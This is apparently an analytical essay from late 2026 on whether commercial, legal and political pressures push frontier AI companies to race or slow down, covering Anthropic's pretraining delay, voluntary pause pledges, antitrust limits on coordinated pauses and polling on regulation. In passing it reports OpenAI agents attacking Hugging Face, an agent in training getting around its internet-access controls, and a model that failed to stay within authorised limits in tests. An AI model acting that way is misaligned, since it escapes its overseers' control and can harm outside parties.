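The delay applies to the training of a model that customers cannot buy yet, and they still pay for existing ones, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. Anthropic can also run those models on chips it would otherwise have used for training. The immediate burden is mostly on staff time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build models.

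The cost could grow once the new model is late. Suppose Anthropic's sales would have doubled over a year, from an annual rate of $65 billion to $130 billion, but the delay keeps them flat for six weeks before they grow at the same pace. Anthropic would then sell about $7 billion less over the year. If sales would have quadrupled, the shortfall would be about $20 billion.

Both figures assume that growth stops completely during the delay, which is too pessimistic while existing models are still winning customers. They also assume that no customer leaves for good, which may be too optimistic. According to The New Republic, two customers, widely thought to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Losing both would cost about $13 billion a year at the July rate. If a rival built even a slightly better model at the right time, a six-week delay could become very expensive.

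Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also kept some newer models from general release while it improves its safeguards, and that Amodei says setbacks in launching models have caused "costly delays". Those delays affect sales sooner than the delay to pretraining does, because the models already exist.

### Why the share price rose

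After Amodei announced the delay on November 30, Anthropic's shares were up about 7% when the market opened and 15.9% when it closed. This suggests investors did not expect the delay to cost the company dearly.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $83 | Price in the public offering |
| November 19 | $97.17 | Close of the first day |
| November 25 | $73.85 | Lowest price of the day |
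| November 27 | $91.88 | Close before the announcement |
| November 30 | $106.45 | Close on the day of the announcement |
| December 3 | $121.04 | Close |

Several other factors were also pushing the price up. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, ahead of the addition. Several investment banks had also begun to recommend the shares, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), which also suggests that Amodei's safety proposals had reassured some investors. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay.

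The rise was also far too large for a cost of this size to be visible in it. It added roughly $200 billion to Anthropic's market value. If investors had marked the company down by a full $7.5 billion, each share would have lost about 55 cents, but the price rose by $14.57 that day. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that the shares kept climbing that week, when the Nasdaq exchange announced that Anthropic would join another index.

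The price does show that investors did not panic at the mention of a delay. They might react differently to a six-month delay, or to one during which OpenAI released a much better model.

### When carelessness costs the company

Profit can also give developers a reason to be careful. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants to know that the agent won't delete them. Brockman said OpenAI had learned that it wins large customers by giving them confidence in its technology and being a dependable long-term partner. An unreliable model can cost its developer money. Anthropic told investors that it might discover a model's new abilities only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense".

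Recruits can also push a company to be careful. A frontier company depends on researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. Some of them choose an employer for its safety practices, and they can leave if they are dissatisfied. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against recursive self-improvement, and a former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The company's rising share price attracts recruits, but such criticism could make hiring harder. Nobody has published figures on how many recruits it has put off.

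Liability could add more pressure. A law that made companies pay for enough of the harm their models do to strangers would raise L, which could turn the two-company example from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that people harmed by its models could sue, and that it might not be able to insure itself adequately. But the threat of lawsuits doesn't deter all harms equally. A $1 billion judgment would take less than 1% of Anthropic's cash, and a $100 billion judgment would take most of it. Once damages exceeded everything the company owned, a worse disaster would cost it nothing more. Victims would also have to prove which model had harmed them. Because lawsuits often take years and a lead over rivals lasts months, an executive could easily decide to pursue immediate sales and contest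 any damages later.

Insurance can turn a possible future loss into a yearly expense. Suppose an insurer thinks a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The insurer would have to charge about $100 million a year just to cover the expected loss. If thorough testing halved the chance, the insurer could charge $50 million a year less, and the company would have a reason to spend up to that much on tests. The insurer would also have a reason to check that the company ran them.

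For this to work, the insurer has to know roughly how likely the damage is. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but they have very few records of AI agents breaking into companies, and none of worse disasters. If they refuse to cover a danger they cannot estimate, the company has to carry the risk itself. That might make its owners more careful, but victims would depend on the company having enough money to compensate them.

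### Can competition make companies safer?

Amodei calls his strategy for using these pressures the "Race to the Top". He accepts that commercial incentives can push companies into a race to the bottom. In his September essay, he wrote that Anthropic had tried to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety.

In the strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top," Anthropic publishes methods for making models safer, so rivals can use them. Its good practices attract talented people, and rivals adopt the same practices to win them back. Its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to organize it, and says that customers and journalists sometimes add to the pressure. He insists that "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before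 somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Yet he admits to "a real tension". A company at the front has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy works, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Critics disagree. Zvi thinks the strategy also pushes rivals to race, and some of the researchers who broke with the company argue that it has moved the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Neither side can show what OpenAI or Google would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

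Customers pay for some kinds of safety but not others. A car buyer benefits from good brakes, but mostly other people breathe the exhaust. Carmakers therefore compete to sell better brakes, while governments had to force them to clean up the exhaust. Reliability in an AI model is like good brakes, and a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon with the model is like cleaner exhaust. A customer who uses the model to write software gets little from that safeguard, and may find it annoying if it blocks harmless requests.

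Recruits may care about those strangers when customers don't, which is why Amodei's argument relies so much on recruits. They can probably persuade a company to publish a safety report or admit an evaluator, because these cost little compared with losing a good researcher. Waiting 60 to 90 days between models could cost billions of dollars, so hiring pressure alone seems unlikely to make other companies do it. Recruits also have to know whether a company is doing what it claims. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins. That makes it hard for recruits to reward the delay, and a less scrupulous rival could easily claim to delay training without doing so.

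David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI even though it admits that its safety work may not keep up. Investors who accept those terms may be content with just enough safety to keep customers and recruits happy, which could be much less than the public needs.

### Would they race without the money?

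Profit may be a powerful reason to race without being the original one. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and was already trying to build AI as capable as people. Amodei says he entered the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research. He continues partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Someone with these beliefs could want to move fast even if he expected no profit.

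Anthropic's voting rules also make it harder to blame outside shareholders if the company keeps racing. The founders have enough votes to slow down even if everyone who bought shares in November objects, unless the Trust's directors stop them. If the founders race anyway, they may want the money themselves, believe the world is safer with Anthropic in front, or fear that a company without the newest models would soon have no influence. Their decisions so far fit all three explanations.

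The prospect of profit explains the size of the race. OpenAI says it collected about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit. Anthropic has raised about a thousand times as much from investors. Without the prospect of profit, ambitious people could still have written papers and trained small models, but they could not have ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

Investors also choose whom to fund. Suppose ten equally talented founders want to build AI, and five of them would wait a year between models. Investors who want growth will mostly back the other five. Those five might care only about science and say very little about profit if an interviewer asked about their motives, but they would still have got the chips because their investors wanted profit.

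A fine or a legal bill reduces the reward for an executive who wants money, and an investor who expects to pay it will look for a safer company. It may have little effect on an executive who believes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will decide humanity's future. In the two-company example, the prize of 100 could just as easily be that power as dollars, and the companies would race for the same reason. To change that executive's mind, someone would have to show that the winner could not control the prize, or that the rivals had stopped.

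## Can companies hold back by their own agreement?

Frontier companies have promised since 2018 to hold back under certain conditions, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did delay important work. OpenAI did so after its own systems misbehaved, and neither company acted under an agreement with its rivals. An agreement to slow down might also be illegal in the United States, where competition law is very strict about rivals jointly limiting what they produce.

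### Promises made before 2026

OpenAI made one of the earliest promises in its 2018 charter. It said that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values was close to being the first to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of work), OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) objects that OpenAI never said which projects would qualify or how anyone would measure "close". OpenAI can therefore always decide that the condition has not been met.

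In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. The organizers wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed. No company paused, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Elon Musk signed the letter even though he had incorporated xAI earlier that month, and xAI released its first model before the end of the year.

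That September, Anthropic took a different approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to match its safeguards to what its models could do, and to pause the training of more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready. The policy did not require anyone else to pause, but it did require Anthropic to test its own models honestly and to keep a costly rule that it had written itself and could change.

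Sixteen companies made a similar promise to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a framework for managing severe risks and set thresholds beyond which those risks were intolerable. A company that couldn't keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. The promise was strong, but each company chose its own thresholds, and the governments set no penalty for breaking it. Twelve companies published frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues scored at only 8% to 35%.

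Some companies also wrote exceptions that depended on what their rivals did. In October 2024, Anthropic added a note to its policy saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to a risk that already existed. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar clause, under which it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment.

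Such clauses could help restraint last. In the repeated game described earlier, each company holds back because it knows the other will race if it races first. But that only works if companies can see how careful their rivals are. If they have to guess, a company that wants to relax its rules can usually find a rival that seems to be doing worse, and the least careful company sets the standard for everyone.

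In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had applied regardless of what other companies did, but Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge had lasted about two and a half years, during which Anthropic's models became much more capable and pausing became much more expensive.

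The new policy relies more on publishing reports of what Anthropic knows about its risks. Zvi appreciates these reports, which he says often contain embarrassing or alarming facts about the companies that write them. He doubts that they would restrain a company that didn't take them seriously. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate scaling policy, which is the one it actually uses.

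### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Anthropic returned to the idea of a pause in June 2026, when its research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge. The institute argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, another developer would take the lead and the pause would not bring about a wider debate.

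Tech Trenches called Anthropic's offer to join a pause "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. That may be too harsh. In an assurance game, where each company would hold back if it expected the others to, a public offer gives rivals a reason to think their own restraint would not be wasted. But nobody was organizing a pause when Anthropic made its offer, so the company gave up nothing by making it.

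In their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One version has 1,171 signatories, and Nolan counted more than 1,200. They asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down or promise to slow down themselves.

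Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. These people help create the pressure they were describing. If they found it too strong to resist alone, a lack of concern among company leaders was probably not the main obstacle.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped establish common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher at OpenAI may privately want a slowdown but assume that nobody at Google agrees. Once researchers at both companies have signed, neither group can keep assuming that about the other. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

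Amodei published his first pacing essay on September 12. He gave two reasons for writing it then. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should behave as if the attack had happened to it. His plan has three steps, each of which needs more people to agree than the one before:

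- Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own and ask governments to make its rivals do so.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limit how fast AI could progress unchecked.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded to the essay within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, and at 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". Berkowitz says Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter.

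Nobody named a date, a speed or a length of delay that day. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators was the only concrete commitment from a rival. Berkowitz wanted to see whether the four men would agree on what "slow" meant. That evening David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

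### What the companies did

OpenAI had already slowed down by then. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, after the attack on Hugging Face. It also slowed its broader development and paused work on Astra. OpenAI said the pause in training for deployment lasted two weeks, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

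OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around the controls on its internet access. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. By late November, Zvi's Thanksgiving update was already discussing the release of Astra 6.2 and a companion model, Sol 6.2.

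Anthropic's delay differs from OpenAI's pauses because no accident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could provide at the time. It therefore moved pretraining from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

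Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic has dropped the condition about rivals but "keeps the exit", because Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic also has discretion over the 14-day wait, because it decides which work is exempt as safety research and which makes models more capable. A study of how a model plans, for example, could serve either purpose. Still, the delay doesn't depend on anyone else, and the companies had said competition made that kind of restraint nearly impossible.

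Three of the companies whose leaders spoke up on September 12 went on to release many new models that autumn.

| Company | Its leader on September 12 | Some models released afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for a slower pace | Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22; Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 |
| OpenAI | Agreed on the need for pacing | Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November |
| Google | Called the direction correct | Four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 |

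OpenAI had also begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra nine days before the essay. At Google, Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei wants to slow.

These releases don't prove that nobody slowed down. Companies probably trained most of the autumn's models before or soon after the essay, so the effects of slower training that autumn might only become visible in 2027. Amodei had also said from the start that pacing would not mean halting progress. But the list might look much the same if all three companies had carried on exactly as before.

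OpenAI has published figures for how the perplexity of its pretrained models improved over time, proposed this as a measure of pace, and asked other companies to publish theirs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. If every company reported it, outsiders could plot how fast each was improving. But they would have to trust the companies' own numbers, which would be comparable only if everyone used the same text. Perplexity would also miss much of what a model learns after pretraining, when developers teach it to use tools and work through long tasks.

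The steps that companies took differ in what they cost and in how much anyone outside could confirm.

| Step | Cost to the company | Could outsiders check it? | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks after Seoul | Small | They could read them, but not see whether staff followed them | A government summit |
| OpenAI's training pause in August | Weeks of work on its main products | Hardly | The attack on Hugging Face |
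| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | They could see that it stayed unreleased, but not why | Poor results in its own tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | Partly, through the evaluators | Amodei's proposal, which OpenAI matched |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Part of its lead | Hardly | Its own decision |

Using evaluators was the only step that one company took in response to another, and it was among the cheapest. The expensive steps did not depend on rivals. Using evaluators may still prove the most useful step, since an evaluator with enough access could confirm a delay, which nobody can do now.

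It is encouraging that OpenAI was willing to stop work when its own models alarmed it. A company that does this evidently expects to bear some of the harm, whether through lawsuits, lost customers or a bad conscience. But an accident at one company gives its rivals much less reason to stop than it gives that company, and may even give them a chance to catch up. Amodei now wants a law as well. Zvi quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

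### Why an agreed pause might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Two bakeries that agree to bake less bread, for example, cannot defend the agreement by arguing that people eat too much bread.

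In his June article, Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example of an automatic antitrust violation. A coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treated the pause as an agreement to limit output, the companies would lose, however good their reasons were.

He tests this on Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, the 2023 proposal for pauses based on tests. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. They would then investigate the danger, and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. How risky this is under antitrust law depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

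- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.

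Almost everything that would make a pause work also helps to prove that an agreement exists. Rivals trust a pause more if it comes with firm commitments, notices, inspections and penalties, but a plaintiff's lawyer would want to show a judge the documents that record them. A pause is safest in court if every company remains free to leave, but no company trusted that kind of pause in 2023.

An agreement that avoids automatic condemnation might still be ruled illegal. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy engineering and endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it a "frontal assault" on the law's basic policy. The court reasoned that Congress had decided in favor of competition, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition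 was dangerous.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had never dealt with the companies. The second reason seems weaker than the first, since a badly designed bridge can also fall on people who never hired the engineer. A court would have to accept that the scale of the danger makes AI different, and judges may hesitate while experts disagree about how large the danger is.

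A company may avoid an agreement even if it would probably win in court. It could face years of litigation, suits by state attorneys general, and damages equal to three times the harm. Suppose 50 million people subscribe to AI services, and a court finds that an agreed slowdown reduced the value of each subscription by $2 a month for a year. The harm would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion.

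Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed such a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs regard the public statements of September 12 as the core of an illegal deal, and the employees' statement from July as an early sign of it. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

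*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, from CBS News, quotes the plaintiffs' central claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. But the plaintiffs first have to show that the companies agreed to something. The three executives who praised the essay did not obviously promise its author anything, and only Altman committed his company to a specific step, which was to let in evaluators rather than to slow down.

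The plaintiffs may also find it hard to prove that they lost anything. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes another case, in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines to choose from. AI subscribers would face a similar problem. The many models released that autumn, which make critics doubt the slowdown, would also make it harder for subscribers to show that it harmed them.

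A different case could count against the idea of a shared auditor. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived claims that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room prices by using the same software. The hotels allegedly each fed private data into it, knew that their rivals did too, and largely followed its recommendations. Another appeals court had ruled for hotels in a similar Las Vegas case in 2025. An auditor would handle safety tests rather than prices, and would have a better reason to exist. But a company's lawyers would notice that dealing only with a middleman had not been enough to end the Atlantic City case.

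### Sharing a warning and agreeing on speed

Most cooperation on safety is easier to defend than a pause. If OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped a test, Google can fix the same weakness, and the two can compete as hard as before. But if they agree not to release new models until March, they stop competing on release dates.

According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, companies can probably share technical information about threats, weaknesses, misuse and defenses, but conversations about when to release a model, how much to spend on training it or how fast the industry should move are closer to what antitrust law forbids. In 2014, US agencies advised that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but that advice did not cover prices, output or strategic plans.

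Companies already cooperate in some of the easier ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released. Felstead suspects that they avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators, and argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that this fear may deter companies from joint testing and shared research even when the benefits are clear. By contrast, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

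Some cases fall between the two, such as an agreement not to release any model that fails a common test. That is a safety standard, but a demanding test could also delay products for months. Sharing information might achieve part of the same result with less legal risk. If one company shows its rivals a serious flaw that their models probably have too, each of them might decide separately to hold its next model back. Sharing information this way would work best for flaws that could embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits, and less well for a danger that its executives doubted.

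### Guidance, letters and exemptions

Felstead and others have proposed several ways for the government to allow agreements on safety. The quickest would be new guidance from the two agencies that enforce antitrust law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. In new guidelines, they could explain when they would weigh the benefits of an agreed pause instead of condemning it automatically.

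A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it describes a specific plan and the department explains how it would apply the law. Felstead suggests that officials could invite companies to request these reviews. Requesting one takes more work than reading a guideline, and a company would have to describe its plans in some detail before knowing whether officials approved.

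Neither of these would bind anyone but the agencies. Private plaintiffs and states could still sue, although Mondaq notes that a court might find official guidance persuasive. The subscribers, for example, did not need any federal official's approval to bring their suit.

Congress could offer stronger protection by building on either of two existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research, and limits damages to the actual harm. In the earlier example, that limit would reduce damages from $3.6 billion to $1.2 billion. But the act excludes agreements to limit output. Felstead would amend it to allow temporary limits, subject to review, that demonstrably reduce a particular risk. The second law, passed in 2015, exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats. A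 similar law for AI would protect the sharing of warnings, but it would not protect an agreement to pause unless Congress added that protection.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says companies approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei asked in September for something that sounds smaller, "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would let executives discuss a slower pace without necessarily letting them agree to one.

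### How officials answered

The agencies began considering new guidance before the calls for a slowdown. They opened an inquiry on February 23, 2026, and accepted comments until May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). In its submission, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked that the guidance specifically cover cooperation on AI safety and security.

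The first official reaction to Amodei's request was hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He thought such companies wanted barriers against new competitors, which he called "moat-digging". But he doesn't oppose guidance in principle, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines.

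Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety, mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity advice, and said anyone at a frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". Bloomberg reported that month that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. It appears not to have issued any by early December 2026.

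Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, said existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety, and that companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products".

Kanter is probably right about sharing warnings and testing models, but he is less convincing about the pace of development. A company can make one product safer without its rivals' help, but it cannot slow the industry alone, and it may lose customers by trying. Officials have mostly said that the law allows cooperation on safety, which is true of warnings and testing, but none of them has said that rivals may agree to slow down.

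Other critics think the companies are using the law as an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few large companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers share his worry that the arrangement would strengthen the largest developers.

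They have a point, because a company can slow down, publish its methods or admit evaluators without anyone's permission. Anthropic's delay shows that the law does not prevent this. But one company's six-week delay is far less than the pause that its research institute described in June. That pause would require several companies to know that the others had stopped, and to have some way to respond if they hadn't. Lawyers still disagree about whether the law allows such coordination. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreed slowdown should count as ordinary cooperation or would need special protection.

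Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require every frontier company to stop at a specified level of danger. The companies would then be obeying a law and would not need to agree among themselves. When he wrote in June, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

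## If most people want rules, why is there so little binding law?

Most Americans say they want the government to do more about AI, but by early December 2026, Congress had passed no law governing how frontier companies test or release their models. A few states and the European Union had passed such laws, though the best-known state bills lost some of their strongest parts during the legislative process.

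### What Americans tell pollsters

In the spring of 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 American adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said too little, 8% too much and 26% about right. The researchers asked again that summer, mostly before news broke of the attack on Hugging Face. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down both sets of answers by party:

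| | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little, February–March | 65% | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Too much, February–March | 8% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| Too little, June–July | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Too much, June–July | 8% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

In its press release, the center gives 72% rather than 61% for independents in the spring, perhaps because it counted them differently. Either way, majorities of all three groups wanted more regulation. The overall rise from 65% to 68% is small enough to be chance.

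Other surveys with different questions also found strong support. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted in March and April 2025, on how important it was that AI systems at least as capable as people be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 78% chose 6 or higher, and 48% chose 10. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 69% thought the government should do more, and 74% thought so in a later Quinnipiac poll that TechRadar reported.

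The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found the strongest support for regulation. In its survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, 73% favored slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% favored an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and it gave respondents short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI before asking for their views. That may have affected the answers, but the other surveys also found majorities for more oversight.

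### What the answers leave out

Someone who tells a pollster that the government has done too little may have no particular law in mind. In the spring Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to, but 33% were not sure. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". A politician can therefore promise to regulate AI without saying how and still please most voters.

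The surveys also asked little about what people would give up. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, so many respondents must have wanted both leadership and oversight, and they did not have to choose. A pollster could ask whether people would still support a rule if it raised the price of their AI subscription by $10 a month or delayed a medicine by a year. Support would probably fall, but nobody can tell from the existing answers by how much.

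It is also hard to know how much AI affects votes. In an exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But the question combined two issues, so someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. Between the two Annenberg surveys that year, opposition to building data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, too large a change to be due to chance.

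*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported shortly before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both findings could be accurate, because a voter can have several major factors and still choose a candidate based on the cost of living. That candidate might then oppose the AI law the voter wanted.

### Why the few can beat the many

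The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group can lose to a small one even when the large group has more to gain in total. People benefit from a good law whether or not they helped pass it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Olson thought this free riding was worst in large groups, where one person's effort makes almost no difference and nobody notices if it is missing.

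Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $2 billion a year and be worth $50 a year to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $12.5 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the country would be better off with the rule. But a company could sensibly spend $20 million to fight it if that raised the chance of defeat by just over one percentage point. Giving $20 to support the rule would make financial sense for an adult only if the donation raised the rule's chance of passing by more than 40 points. So most adults would do nothing while the companies hired lobbyists.

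Olson also noticed that in a small group, the member with the most at stake may pay for the whole effort because its own gain exceeds the cost. Large groups can organize if they offer members something that outsiders can't get, such as a union's legal help. People who want AI companies to be more careful have no obvious equivalent.

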